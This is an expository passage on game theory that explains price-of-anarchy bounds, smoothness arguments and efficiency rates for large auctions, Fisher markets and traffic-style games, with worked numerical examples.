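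*Large Multi-Unit Auctions with a Large Bidder* (Baisa and Burkett, 2017) finds a similar problem in auctions. The model has one large bidder and a continuum of small ones, none of whom can influence the price. In one example, one unit of a divisible good is for sale. The small bidders together want exactly one unit, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The large bidder could use the whole unit and values it at a constant v per unit, also between 0 and 1.

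In a uniform-price auction, the small bidders bid their true values. If the large bidder bids B, she outbids everyone with a value below B, so she wins a quantity B at a price of B. Her payoff, B(v − B), is highest at B = v/2, so she buys v/2, although the efficient amount is v. If v = 1, she gets half the good instead of all of it. The rest goes to small bidders whose values average 3/4, so welfare is 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8, and the ratio of efficient to actual welfare is 8/7. The large bidder can hold the price down even though each small bidder has no influence.

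Changing the auction format can help. In a pay-as-bid auction, small bidders, like the large one, bid below their values. If the large bidder's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, each bidder bids half her own value, so the allocation is efficient. But Baisa and Burkett give an example in which the uniform-price auction is efficient and the pay-as-bid auction isn't, so neither format always solves the problem of a large bidder.

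### Why the kind of uncertainty matters

Even without a large bidder, random supply doesn't always remove the loss. Feldman and colleagues show this with two goods, A and B, which a seller offers in separate uniform-price auctions at the same time. There are three groups of t bidders:

- the first group wants one unit of A, worth 1/2 to each of them;
- the second group wants one unit of B, also worth 1/2;
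- the third group is flexible and wants one unit of either good, worth 1.

The supply of each good is equally likely to be any number from 0 to t, and bidders must bid before they know it. In one equilibrium, each flexible bidder picks an auction at random and bids 1 there, while all other bidders bid truthfully.

Suppose that t is 1,000 and that 200 units of A and 900 units of B turn up. About 500 flexible bidders have chosen each auction, so 300 of those bidding for A get nothing, while 400 units of B go to people who value them at only 1/2. Welfare is 200 + 500 + 200 = 900. The best allocation would give a unit to every flexible bidder and the remaining 100 units to people who value them at 1/2. Welfare would then be 1,050.

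Averaged over all possible supplies, welfare at this equilibrium is 7t/8 and the best achievable welfare is 11t/12. The ratio of the best achievable welfare to equilibrium welfare is 22/21, or about 1.048, and does not change as t grows.

Bidding in both auctions wouldn't help a flexible bidder. If she bids in one, the good is plentiful with probability 1/2, in which case she pays 1/2 and gains 1/2, so her expected payoff is 1/4. If she bids in both and both goods are plentiful, she wins two units, pays 1 in total and gains nothing. She profits only when exactly one good is plentiful, which also happens with probability 1/2, so she cannot expect more than 1/4.

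Nobody in this example has a noticeable effect on prices. The bidders lose welfare because they don't know which good will be plentiful, and making the market larger doesn't give them that information.

The loss is bigger with many goods. Suppose there are m goods, the t flexible bidders would accept any of them, and the supply of each is uniform between 0 and 2t/m. When m is large, high and low supplies balance out, and the total is almost certainly close to t. The best allocation then serves nearly every flexible bidder, for welfare of about t. But bidders still have to guess which goods will be plentiful. Equilibrium welfare remains 7t/8, so the ratio rises to 8/7, or about 1.143.

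This loss also depends on the goods being sold in separate auctions. In Cole and Tao's model, bidders report how much they would value each combination of goods, and one mechanism sets all the prices and allocates everything after the supply is known. This lets a flexible bidder ask for whichever good turns out to be cheaper. Random supply is enough for efficiency in their setting, under some conditions on what people want.

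For separate auctions, Feldman and colleagues prove that random arrival of bidders is enough. Random arrival may differ from random supply partly because it creates less uncertainty. If 1,000 bidders each have a 10% chance of staying away, the number who arrive typically varies by about 9 or 10, or roughly 1%. Bidders can't predict the exact count, but there is little doubt about which goods will be scarce. In the example with goods A and B, supply typically varies by almost 30% of t. If each supply instead stayed within about √t of t/2, the same bids would misplace at most about √t units, a share of the market that shrinks toward zero as t grows.

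However, random arrival has its own difficulties when people bid on bundles. In a greedy auction, the auctioneer goes through the bids from highest to lowest and gives each bidder her bundle if all the items in it are still available. Feldman and colleagues consider an auction with k units each of two items and the following bidders:

| Bidder | Wants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The second item | 2 |
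| A very large group (2ᵏ bidders) | One of each item | 1 |
| 1 | The first item | 1/2 |
| 2 | The first item | 1/4 |

If bidder 0 stays away, k members of the large group take everything. If she turns up, she takes a unit of the second item, so only k − 1 of them can get a pair. This leaves one unit of the first item for bidder 1, who pays 1/4 for it if bidder 2 is there and nothing otherwise.

Bidder 0 doesn't want the first item, but her arrival decides whether any of it is left over. The large group has so many members that at least k of them nearly always turn up, so their random absences don't make the count less certain. Bidder 1 also keeps her influence. Without her, bidder 2 would win the last unit for free, so bidder 1's presence raises the price from 0 to 1/4. If bidder 1 turns up, this happens with probability about (1 − δ)², however large k is.

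The example shows that one natural way of proving greedy auctions with random arrival efficient fails, because a bidder who ignores her own effect on prices can be wrong by a fixed amount. It does not show that these auctions are inefficient, since almost all the welfare comes from the large group. Random supply of each item avoids the problem with the proof, even though it was the wrong kind of uncertainty for the separate auctions.

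### Measures of size and influence

There are several definitions of what has to be large or small, and the simplest uses each player's share of the total. Cole and Tao apply it to Fisher markets, in which buyers have fixed budgets and no other use for their money. They define a market's size as the sum of all budgets divided by the largest budget. A thousand equal buyers give a size of 1,000, but if one buyer has half the money, the size is 2 however many others there are. This measure would detect the big user of the communication link but not the bullies, who each want only one of n units.

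For auctions, Cole and Tao therefore use the number L from above. They assume that, given the supplies of all the other goods, each possible supply of a good has a probability of at most 1/L, and that each bidder wants only a limited number of items. The probability limit implies that the average supply of each good is at least about L/2. But a large supply does not guarantee a large L, because L is 1 if the supply is certain to be a million units.

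A more general measure is a player's influence, which *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) defines as the amount by which her actions can change the probability of a collective outcome. A player is pivotal if her influence exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper proves that players have the most influence under a simple majority rule with identically distributed signals, and that the number of pivotal players has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the total number of players.

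Majority voting illustrates this limit. Suppose everybody else votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. One more vote matters only if the others are tied. The chance of a tie is about 8% with 100 other voters, 0.8% with 10,000 and 0.08% with a million. With a threshold of 1%, everybody is pivotal in groups of up to about 6,400 people, and nobody is in larger groups. With a threshold of 10%, the limit is about 64. The maximum number of pivotal players is therefore roughly proportional to one over the square of the threshold.

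Such a limit requires some randomness in what players do. Suppose a project goes ahead only if everybody contributes. If each player is certain that the others will contribute, every player is pivotal, even if there are a million. If each contribution independently has a 1% chance of failing, one player's influence is the probability that all the other contributions succeed. This is 37% with 100 players and about 0.004% with 1,000.

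But limiting the number of pivotal players doesn't guarantee efficiency, because a few can remain. In Johari and Tsitsiklis's game, a single pivotal player can cause a loss of 25%.

Ehud Kalai's 2004 paper *Large Robust Games* instead uses two conditions on payoffs. Semi-anonymity means that a player's payoff depends on her own type and action and on the proportions of other players with each type and action, but not on who they are. Continuity means that a small change in these proportions changes payoffs only slightly, however many players there are. Since one of n players changes the proportions by only about 1/n, her effect on anyone else is small when n is large, even without randomness. Traffic can satisfy these conditions if delays increase smoothly with the number of cars. The copied bullying auction violates continuity, because one extra bid of 101 moves the price from 0 to 101 however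 small a fraction of the bids it is.

A trader may also have influence because of what she knows. McLean, Peck and Postlewaite (2004) point out in *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* that somebody who trades very little can still move the price if her trade reveals important information. They use a measure called informational size, which McLean and Postlewaite introduced in 2002. Roughly, a trader is informationally small if people who already knew everybody else's information would hardly change their beliefs after learning hers.

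In their example, each producer makes one widget, of either type 1 or type 2, at no cost. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Type 1 widgets are worth 25 to consumers in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Type 2 widgets are worth 10 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. Consumers don't know the state, but each producer gets an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Consumers see which widgets are for sale and pay what they expect them to be worth.

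It would be best for each producer to follow her signal. If it points to state 2, for example, a type 2 widget is worth 8 on average and a type 1 widget only 5. But suppose there is only one producer, so that her choice of widget is the only evidence consumers have about the state, however small her output. If they expect her to follow her signal, they will take a type 1 widget as evidence of state 1 and pay 20 for it. She will then make type 1 whatever her signal, because type 2 sells for only 8.

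With many producers, consumers can work out the state from the mix of widgets, and one widget hardly changes their beliefs. A producer whose signal points to state 2 then expects a type 1 widget to sell for about 5, so she prefers to make type 2. In this example, following the signal brings an expected price of 8 however many producers there are. Ignoring it and making type 1 brings an expected price of about 16 with two producers, 9.5 with five and 7.6 with seven, so seven producers are enough to make following the signal worthwhile.

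Even then, honesty is not the only equilibrium. If every producer makes type 1 regardless of her signal, consumers learn nothing and pay 12.5 per widget. No producer gains by switching, because a type 2 widget can never sell for more than 10. Average welfare per widget is 12.5, compared with 14 if producers followed their signals. The ratio of 14 to 12.5, which is 1.12, is the same with seven producers or seven million, although each producer is informationally small in the larger market.

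## How can every equilibrium be bounded without solving the game?

In most games, nobody can write down the equilibria. Take the earlier first-price auction in which one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. When the first bidder's value is v, Roughgarden and colleagues report, she bids

4/(3v) × (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4)),

and most auctions with unequal bidders have no such formula. The smoothness method does without one. It uses only the fact that no player at an equilibrium can gain by switching to another strategy. Each player therefore gets at least what she would get from any alternative strategy we care to pick. If we pick the alternatives well, these minimum payoffs guarantee a large share of the best achievable welfare.

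### A bound from one deviation

In a first-price auction, let v be the highest value and p the highest bid. Suppose the bidder with value v switches her bid to v/2. If she wins, her payoff is v/2. If she loses, her payoff is zero, but someone else has bid at least v/2, so p is at least v/2. In both cases, her payoff is at least v/2 − p.

At an equilibrium, her actual payoff must be at least this high. The other bidders get at least zero, because they can always bid nothing, and the seller gets p. Welfare is therefore at least

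(v/2 − p) + p = v/2,

and the price of anarchy is at most 2, however many bidders there are.

In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) use a deviation in which the bidder draws a random bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, or about 0.63v, with probability density 1/(v − x). Winning with a bid of x earns her v − x, which cancels the density, so every bid level above p adds the same amount to her expected payoff. That payoff is therefore at least 0.63v − p, which lowers the bound from 2 to about 1.58.

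If she knew p, she could bid just above it and get almost v − p. The same addition would then show that no welfare is lost. The bound of 1.58 is above 1 because she has to bid without knowing p. Hartline shows that this kind of uncertainty reduces welfare by at most a fraction 1/e, about 37%, in any mechanism where winners pay their bids.

### The smoothness inequality

Roughgarden turned this type of argument into a general condition on games, and Syrgkanis and Tardos adapted it to mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's actions into an allocation and payments. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any values the players may have, each player i has a deviation aᵢ* such that every combination of actions a satisfies

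Σ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·R(a).

The left side adds up what each player would get if she switched to her deviation while the others kept to a. OPT is the best achievable welfare, and R(a) is the total of all payments at a. The inequality must hold for all actions. The first-price auction satisfies it with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1 if the highest-value bidder's deviation is to bid half her value and everyone else's is to bid zero.

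The bound on the price of anarchy follows in four steps, where W is welfare at an equilibrium a:

1. No player gains by deviating, so uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) for each i. Adding these up gives Σ uᵢ(a) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·R.
2. Welfare is the sum of payoffs and payments. Adding R to both sides gives W ≥ λ·OPT + (1 − μ)·R.
3. If μ is at most 1, the last term cannot be negative, so W ≥ λ·OPT.
4. If μ is above 1, the last term can be negative. But players can stay out of the mechanism, so on average they pay no more than they receive in value, and R ≤ W. Putting W in place of R gives μ·W ≥ λ·OPT.

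In either case,

price of anarchy = OPT/W ≤ max{1, μ}/λ.

Here λ measures how much of her value a player can secure by deviating, and μ measures how far the prices players would have to beat can exceed the seller's revenue. Hartline gives an example where μ must be large. An auctioneer sells m items, accepts the set of compatible bids with the highest total, and charges the winners their bids. Two bidders each want all m items, and m other bidders each want a different single item. All of them value what they want at 1.

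Suppose the two big bidders bid 1 and the small ones bid 0. A small bidder would have to bid 1 to win on her own, which would leave her no profit, so this is an equilibrium. Welfare is 1 instead of m. The small bidders face prices that add up to m, but the seller collects only 1. No one can earn a positive payoff by deviating, so the inequality requires 0 ≥ λm − μ, which means μ/λ is at least m.

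For games with costs, such as traffic, the corresponding condition is

Σ cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s),

where C is total cost and s* is the best outcome. At an equilibrium s, C(s) is at most the left side. Moving μ·C(s) across gives (1 − μ)·C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ), provided that μ is below 1. If players share resources whose costs rise linearly with the number of users, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work for any number of players, and the bound is 5/2.

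The second-price auction isn't smooth. In the bullying equilibrium, the bids are 101 and 0 and the seller collects nothing. No deviation earns the high-value bidder more than 0 or the bully more than 1, so the inequality requires 1 ≥ 100λ. Since the high value can be arbitrarily large, no positive λ works for all second-price auctions.

### Letting the inequality fail by a little

Feldman and colleagues weaken the condition for games that grow. A sequence of mechanisms is (λ, μ)-smooth in the large if, for any ε above zero, every mechanism in the sequence with enough players satisfies

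Σ uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ(1 − ε)·OPT − μ·R(s).

The four steps above show that the price of anarchy is at most max{1, μ}/(λ(1 − ε)). If λ = μ = 1 and ε is 5%, this is about 1.053. The bound applies to an auction with finitely many bidders and approaches max{1, μ}/λ as their number grows.

Copying the bullying auction n times doesn't make it smooth in the large. The bullies could still get at most 1 each while the high-value bidders get nothing, so the inequality would require n ≥ 100λ(1 − ε)n, which is equally strict for every n.

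To show that a sequence is smooth in the large, Feldman and colleagues use an approximate utility, which is usually the payoff a player would get if her action had no effect on prices. Call it Uᵢ. It has to meet two conditions:

- It differs from the true payoff uᵢ by at most ε for every player, all possible values and every combination of actions, and ε tends to zero as n grows.
- It satisfies the smoothness inequality, with the true OPT and the true payments on the right side.

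The first condition allows us to replace U with u at a cost of at most ε per player:

Σ uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − nε ≥ λ·OPT − μ·R(s) − nε.

Now suppose that OPT grows in proportion to the number of players, so that OPT ≥ ρn for some fixed ρ above zero. Then nε is at most (ε/ρ)·OPT, and

Σ uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ (λ − ε/ρ)·OPT − μ·R(s).

Since ε tends to zero and ρ doesn't change, the sequence is smooth in the large. For example, with 1,000 players, an error of 0.1 per player and a best achievable welfare of 2 per player, the total error is 100, which is 5% of the best achievable total of 2,000.

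The approximation must hold for every combination of actions because the proof does not identify which combinations are equilibria. An approximate utility based on price-taking would fail the first condition in Thomson's market, where nearly fixed reports give each trader a large influence on the price.

The proof can also fail if OPT grows too slowly. Suppose the error per player is 1/√n, so the total error is √n. If OPT is proportional to n, the error's share of OPT shrinks to zero as n grows. But if OPT is proportional to √n, the error remains a fixed share of OPT and may be as large as OPT. With a single item for sale and bounded values, OPT doesn't grow, so the error per player would have to shrink faster than 1/n.

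Even if the proof fails in this way, the equilibria could still be efficient. Sometimes counting the errors more carefully repairs the proof. If k units are for sale, at most k bidders should win anything, and the others can deviate to bidding zero, which involves no error. The total error is then kε instead of nε. Feldman and colleagues have a separate proof for uniform-price auctions that allows supply to grow more slowly than the number of bidders, as long as it grows without limit.

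### A uniform-price auction step by step

Suppose k identical units are for sale and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Let P be the price at the current bids, and let P₋ᵢ be the price without bidder i, which is the (k + 1)th highest bid among the others. Bidder i's approximate utility is what she would get if every bid she makes above P₋ᵢ won a unit at that price.

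Let xᵢ be the number of units she gets in the efficient allocation, and let her deviation be to bid her true value for each of these units and zero for any others. If her value for a unit is above P₋ᵢ, she wins it and gains the difference. If it isn't, she gains nothing, which is at least as good as the difference. Her approximate utility is therefore at least

vᵢ(xᵢ) − xᵢ·P₋ᵢ.

Removing a bidder's bids cannot raise the price, so P₋ᵢ ≤ P. At most k units are available, so the xᵢ add up to at most k. Adding the inequalities for all bidders gives

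Σ Uᵢ(deviation) ≥ OPT − k·P = OPT − R.

The last step works because the auction either sells all k units at P or has a price of zero. So λ = μ = 1, and there is no loss in the limit if the approximation holds.

The three-unit auction with bidders A, B and C shows what happens if it does not. At the equilibrium where everybody bids zero for a second unit, the price is 0, and it would still be 0 without A. If A deviated to bidding 10 and 6, her approximate utility would be 16. B's deviation would give her 9 and C's would give nothing, so the total is exactly OPT − R, or 25. But A's true payoff would be only 6, because her deviation would raise the price. With three units, the error is far too big for the bound to be useful.

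The bullying auction also satisfies the inequality for approximate utilities. When n bullies bid 101 for n units, a high-value bidder who bids 100 has an approximate utility of 100, because the price without her is 0. Her true payoff is 0, and this gap remains for every n. So the proof does not rule out bullying unless the approximation is accurate.

Uncertainty about who turns up does this. Take a bidder who makes a single bid b. To win, she must beat the kth highest rival bid, and this is also the price she pays. Her approximate utility uses the (k + 1)th highest rival bid for both purposes. There are two sources of error:

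- She wins in both cases but pays a different price. The difference is the gap between two neighbouring rival bids.
- She wins only in the approximate version, which happens when exactly k rival bids are above b.

Suppose all bids and values are between 0 and B, and let q be the highest probability, over all bid levels, that exactly k rival bids lie above that level. The expected gap is then at most qB. The second error has probability at most q and costs at most B, so the total error is at most 2qB. In the bullying auction with no uncertainty, q is 1. If each bidder independently stays away with some fixed probability, q tends to zero as k grows, by the earlier bound on exact counts.

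Random arrival also makes the efficient allocation uncertain, so a bidder may not know xᵢ when she bids. With one good, this doesn't matter, because if she bids truthfully for all the units she wants, the same inequality holds whatever xᵢ is. But when several goods are sold in separate auctions, she needs some idea of which good to bid on. Feldman and colleagues note that random supply is enough only if the deviation depends solely on the bidder's own values. The flexible bidders in the earlier example with goods A and B had no such deviation.

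At the equilibria the theorem covers, every bidder knows exactly how her bids affect the price and takes full advantage of it. The approximate utility is only an intermediate step in the calculation, and the players couldn't all receive it at once. In the copied bullying auction, for instance, it assumes that every high-value bidder would win a unit at a price of zero, although the bullies already have all the units. Feldman and colleagues add that if people did act on these approximate utilities, their behaviour would still be close to an equilibrium and nearly efficient.

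### Unknown values and learning

The deviations in the smoothness inequality can depend on every bidder's values, but a bidder usually knows only her own. Syrgkanis and Tardos solve this by having each bidder draw imaginary values for her rivals from the known distributions and choose the deviation that suits those values.

Her rivals' actual bids depend on their real values, which may be quite different from her guess. But the inequality holds for any values combined with any bids, so they don't have to match. Averaging over the real and imaginary values gives

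expected total payoff ≥ λ·(expected OPT) − μ·(expected payments),

and steps 2 to 4 then give the same bound for every Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The players' values must be independent for this to work. Otherwise, a bidder's own value would tell her something about the bids she faces, and her guess would no longer be unrelated to them.

The bound also applies to players who never reach an equilibrium but learn from experience. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and enters four first-price auctions, where the highest rival bids are 3, 7, 3 and 7. If she bids 8 each time, she earns 2 per round, or 8 in total. Her best single bid, just above 3, would have won twice and earned about 14, so her regret is about 6, or 1.5 per round.

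In no-regret learning, the average regret per round tends to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Simple algorithms achieve this whatever the other players do, with total regret over T rounds growing no faster than about √T. The algorithms don't require information about other players' values, and their choices don't have to converge.

The proof applies the smoothness inequality to each round and takes the average. Over many rounds, a no-regret player earns at least as much as her deviation would have, apart from a vanishing error. This guarantee replaces step 1, and the other steps are unchanged, so average welfare is at least λ/max{1, μ} of the optimum in the long run.

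For the bound to hold under ordinary no-regret learning, each player's deviation must be the same in every round. Syrgkanis and Tardos use a weaker definition of smoothness that lets the deviation depend on what the player was about to do, which helps with auctions held one after another. Their general result therefore needs a stronger kind of learning, in which a player also cannot gain by replacing one strategy with another wherever she used it. The definition of smooth in the large fixes each deviation in advance, so ordinary no-regret learning is enough.

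### Compared with solving a limit game

Economists had usually studied large games by describing their equilibria. One approach is to solve a nonatomic game and then prove that the equilibria of large finite games converge to its equilibria, which is often difficult.

Feldman and colleagues skip both steps because they only want to know about welfare. They still rely on Swinkels for their argument about exact counts, which they need to show that approximate and true utilities converge. They also point out that previous results in economics dealt only with games that become fully efficient in the limit, whereas smoothness gives a bound even when some loss remains.

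However, a smoothness proof provides much less information than solving the game. A solution can show how much people bid, who wins and how much the seller earns, but a smoothness bound only limits the total loss, and it may be loose. For example, a first-price auction loses nothing when all the bidders' values have the same distribution, yet the general smoothness bound is 1.58.

### What a welfare bound does not rule out

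*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) objects that an outcome can satisfy such a bound and still be terrible for everybody. Suppose that 100 players each choose one of two identical resources, and each player's cost is the number of players using the same resource. The best outcome is an even split, with a cost of 50 each. If everyone uses the same resource, each player's cost is 100, so the total cost is twice the optimum, which is within the bound of 5/2.

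But a player can guarantee herself an expected cost of 50.5 by tossing a coin to choose her resource. Whatever the other 99 players do, on average half of them will be on her resource, and she adds 1 herself. The bound therefore allows an outcome in which every player's cost is almost twice what she could have guaranteed.

The example is correct, but the crowded outcome isn't an equilibrium, because any player who switched would lower her cost from 100 to 1. No-regret learning also rules it out as a long-run outcome. In every round, the costs of the two resources to a given player add up to 101, so always using the one with the lower average cost would cost her at most 50.5 per round, and a no-regret player's average cost is no higher than this in the long run. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that more outcomes satisfy the bound than no-regret learning can produce.

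So the objection doesn't affect the theorem, which bounds equilibria without implying that every outcome within the bound is reasonable. It does show that a good ratio is weak evidence about how individual players fare. The bound for large games of this type is lower, at 4/3, and excludes the crowded outcome. But it would still allow 75 randomly chosen players to crowd onto one resource. The ratio would then be 1.25, and each player's expected cost would be 62.5, still more than 50.5.

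They also construct games with linear costs in which no-regret players use strictly dominated strategies in every round, meaning that some other strategy would have been better whatever the others did. This is possible because regret compares a player's choices only with using one strategy throughout. If she alternates between two bad strategies, a different replacement may be better for each, and neither replacement has to do better when used in every round. The welfare bound still holds for these players, so it doesn't guarantee sensible behavior. The algorithms in this construction are chosen to produce the bad result, so it doesn't show that ordinary learning tends to produce it.

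Piliouras and colleagues also examine games that reach the bound of 5/2 exactly. In one of them, three players each choose between a set of two resources and a set of three, and the cost of using a resource is the number of players using it. If all choose their smaller sets, nobody shares a resource and each player has a cost of 2. If all choose their larger sets, each player has one resource to herself and shares each of the other two with one other player, so her cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If she switched to her smaller set, she would share one resource with one other player and the other resource with both, so her cost would still be 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a ratio of 5/2.

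The equilibrium depends on this exact tie. If one of the other players chooses her smaller set with probability q, the larger set costs 2q more than the smaller one, so even a 1% chance that somebody else will switch gives a player a reason to switch too. Piliouras and colleagues prove that a broad class of gradual learning processes moves away from this equilibrium, so players who learn this way would be very unlikely to end up there.

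## How efficient do large auctions and markets become, and how fast?

Researchers have proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in several kinds of large auction and market, though at very different speeds. One theorem requires 640,000 units to guarantee 90% of the best achievable welfare, but a market with ten buyers and ten sellers can lose only a quarter of one percent. Much of the difference comes from the theorems' assumptions. The slow guarantees cover almost any values and bids, while the fast ones apply when traders' values are spread out smoothly.

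### One good, many units

Swinkels (1999), in *Asymptotic Efficiency for Discriminatory Private Value Auctions*, studies pay-as-bid auctions in which bidders may want several units and may draw their values from different distributions. The equilibria are usually inefficient and very difficult to solve for, but he proves, without computing them, that they come arbitrarily close to efficiency as the number of bidders grows. Swinkels (2001) also covers uniform-price auctions and allows total demand and supply to be uncertain. Cole and Tao note that the uniform price can be the highest losing bid, the lowest winning bid or a mixture of the two.

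In a small pay-as-bid auction, units go to the wrong people because bidders face different competition. In the earlier first-price auction with unequal bidders, the weaker bidder faced a strong rival and the stronger bidder faced a weak one, so they bid differently at the same value. If thousands of others also took part, these two bidders would face nearly the same rival bids and have nearly the same reasons to bid below their values.

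Suppose very many bidders want one unit each, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and supply is equally likely to be any share of the number of bidders. If all the others bid half their own values, each bidder faces the same choice as in the earlier auction with two uniform values, so she should bid half her value too, whichever distribution her value came from. The units therefore go to the bidders with the highest values, whatever the supply.

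Without an assumption about size, the uniform-price auction has no finite bound, because of bullying. Baisa and Burkett point out in *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder* that Swinkels' results apply when each bidder wants a negligible part of the total. Treasury bills, new shares and carbon permits are all sold in auctions of these kinds, and whether they meet this condition depends on how much the largest buyers want.

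### Several goods in separate auctions

Feldman and colleagues extend the result for uniform-price auctions to m goods, each sold in its own auction at the same time. The supply of each good grows in proportion to the number of bidders, n. Each bidder wants at most a fixed number of units of each good and stays away with probability δ. The price of anarchy then tends to 1 as n grows, with an error of order 1/√n.

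The theorem allows goods to be worth more together than apart, which usually makes separate auctions much less efficient. In the worst case, separate second-price auctions for m goods lose efficiency by a factor of at least the order of √m with such bidders, or on the order of tenfold for a hundred goods. Bidders also can't express their values for every combination of goods. With ten goods and one unit of each, a bidder submits ten bids but might care about 1,023 combinations.

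Suppose a bidder values a flight and a hotel room at 300 together and at almost nothing apart. The proof compares her equilibrium payoff with what she would get by bidding 300 for each if her bids didn't change the prices. If both prices are below 300, she wins both and gets 300 minus the two prices. If the flight costs 300 or more, she may win only the room and lose its price, but buying both would have left her no better off. In both cases, her payoff is at least 300 minus the two prices, which is what the smoothness inequality requires.

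This deviation ignores her effect on prices, so the proof also has to show that one bid rarely matters, because it affects the price only if an exact number of higher bids arrives. The number of arrivals follows a binomial distribution, whose highest probability is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation. When 1,000 rivals each turn up with probability 90%, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5.

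This gives the earlier figure of about 4%. With four times as many bidders, the standard deviation doubles and the probability halves, which explains the 1/√n rate.

### How large is large enough?

Feldman and colleagues also give an explicit bound. Suppose each bidder makes one bid per good, no bid or value exceeds H, and the best achievable welfare is at least ρ per bidder. Then welfare at every equilibrium is at least a share 1 − ε of the maximum if the number of units of each good is at least

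144 × m² × (H/ρ)² ÷ (ε² × δ × (1 − δ)).

(The published theorem has ρ² in the numerator, but the steps of its proof put it in the denominator. This also makes more sense, because a given error per bidder matters less when there is more welfare per bidder.)

If H is twice ρ, the formula gives these sizes:

| Share of welfare guaranteed | Chance that a bidder stays away | Number of goods | Sufficient units of each good |
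|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 230,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 640,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 1 | 5.8 million |
| 99% | 10% | 1 | 64 million |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 64 million |

An online advertising market might reach these sizes, but most auctions wouldn't. If bidders want up to two units of each good, the market must be more than a hundred times larger.

However, these sizes are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses a bound on the binomial probability that is about five times too high. Since the required size depends on the square of this probability, using the normal approximation instead would reduce 640,000 to about 23,000. The proof also assumes that every bidder makes the largest possible error at the same time.

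With one good and one unit per bidder, truthful bidding is optimal whatever the others do. If everybody bids truthfully, the auction loses no welfare at any size, and the 640,000 units are needed only to rule out equilibria in which some people bid above their values. The formula therefore shows how the guarantee depends on the market, but it is a poor estimate of how much welfare a particular auction loses.

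The guarantee depends on δ and is better when more bidders stay away, but it compares the equilibrium only with the best allocation among those who turn up. A seller who turned bidders away at random would make the auction less predictable, but would also lose some of the people who value the goods most.

### One mechanism for all goods

Cole and Tao study auctions in which a single mechanism sets Walrasian prices for all the goods together. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in these auctions is at most 4 in a market of any size if no bidder risks paying more than her bundle is worth to her. They also give an example where it approaches 2.

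In a version of their example, two bidders want one item each. The first values item A at 1.9 and item B at 1, and the second has the opposite preferences. Each bids 1 for the item she likes less and nothing for her favourite, so each wins the item she likes less at a price of zero. Neither deviates, because winning her favourite instead would add 0.9 in value but require her to pay the other's bid of 1. Welfare is therefore 2 instead of 3.8.

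This equilibrium is inefficient because the two bidders have settled on the wrong items. Nobody bids above her value. Demand reduction plays no role, because each bidder wants only one item. An efficient equilibrium also exists, as it always does in this mechanism under the conditions that Paes Leme and colleagues assume.

As with bullying, copying the bidders and items many times does not remove the bad equilibrium. But if there were a chance of one more unit of A, a bidder who prefers A would have a reason to bid for it.

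Cole and Tao show that uncertain supply removes such losses in general in large markets. The loss is at most proportional to (log L)/L where, as before, no exact supply has probability above 1/L. Besides limited demand, the theorem assumes that the goods are gross substitutes, so a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. This excludes the traveller who wants both a flight and a room.

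But Cole and Tao assume less than Feldman and colleagues about how high values can be. They allow arbitrarily high values as long as the averages are bounded, so a few bidders may value an item thousands of times more than most do.

How many bidders this takes depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose there is one good, each bidder wants at most two units, and the best achievable welfare per bidder is at least half of the highest average value of a unit. By Cole and Tao's formula, a 90% guarantee requires an L of about 37,000. If all supplies from zero up to some maximum are equally likely, a maximum of about 37,000 units is enough. But if supply is the number of heads in N coin tosses, where N is the number of bidders, L is only about 1.25√N, so the same guarantee requires nearly 900 million bidders.

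This is why Cole and Tao's rate for the coin-toss case is (log N)/√N, similar to the rate for separate auctions. Their rate reflects how slowly the coin tosses become unpredictable relative to the size of the market. With two goods instead of one, the required L rises to about 800,000, so this guarantee is also far from practical for most auctions.

### When everybody spends a fixed budget

Cole and Tao get a much better guarantee for Fisher markets, where buyers spend fixed budgets. The goods are divisible, and each buyer reports her preferences. If L is now the sum of all budgets divided by the largest one, the price of anarchy with m goods is at most

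e^(m/L).

With ten goods and 1,000 buyers with equal amounts of money, the bound is e^0.01, or about 1.01. With 10,000 such buyers, it is about 1.001. If one buyer has half the money, L is 2 and the bound is e⁵, or about 148, which is too large to be useful.

The theorem does not require uncertainty. A buyer in this market cannot do what the bully does, because all the money gets spent, so the total cost of the goods always equals the total of the budgets. Whatever she reports, her presence raises that total by exactly her own budget, and when goods are gross substitutes, none of the prices falls. A buyer with a thousandth of the money therefore adds only a thousandth of the total cost, whereas a single bid in the copied bullying auction raises the price of every unit from 0 to 101.

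Cole and Tao compare the equilibrium with the Walrasian equilibrium that truthful reports would produce, after scaling each buyer's utility to be proportional to her budget there. This differs from the usual price of anarchy, which uses the highest achievable welfare as the benchmark. They consider that benchmark too demanding, because it may be an allocation that no prices could produce. Others who used it found losses of at least the order of √n with n buyers. The bound of 1.01 therefore shows that misreporting does little harm in a large Fisher market, but not that the market maximises total utility.

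Efficiency also depends on buyers' preferences. Cole and Tao assume that doubling everything a buyer gets doubles her utility, and that goods are gross substitutes. If buyers instead want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, some markets with m goods have a ratio of at least m even when L is large.

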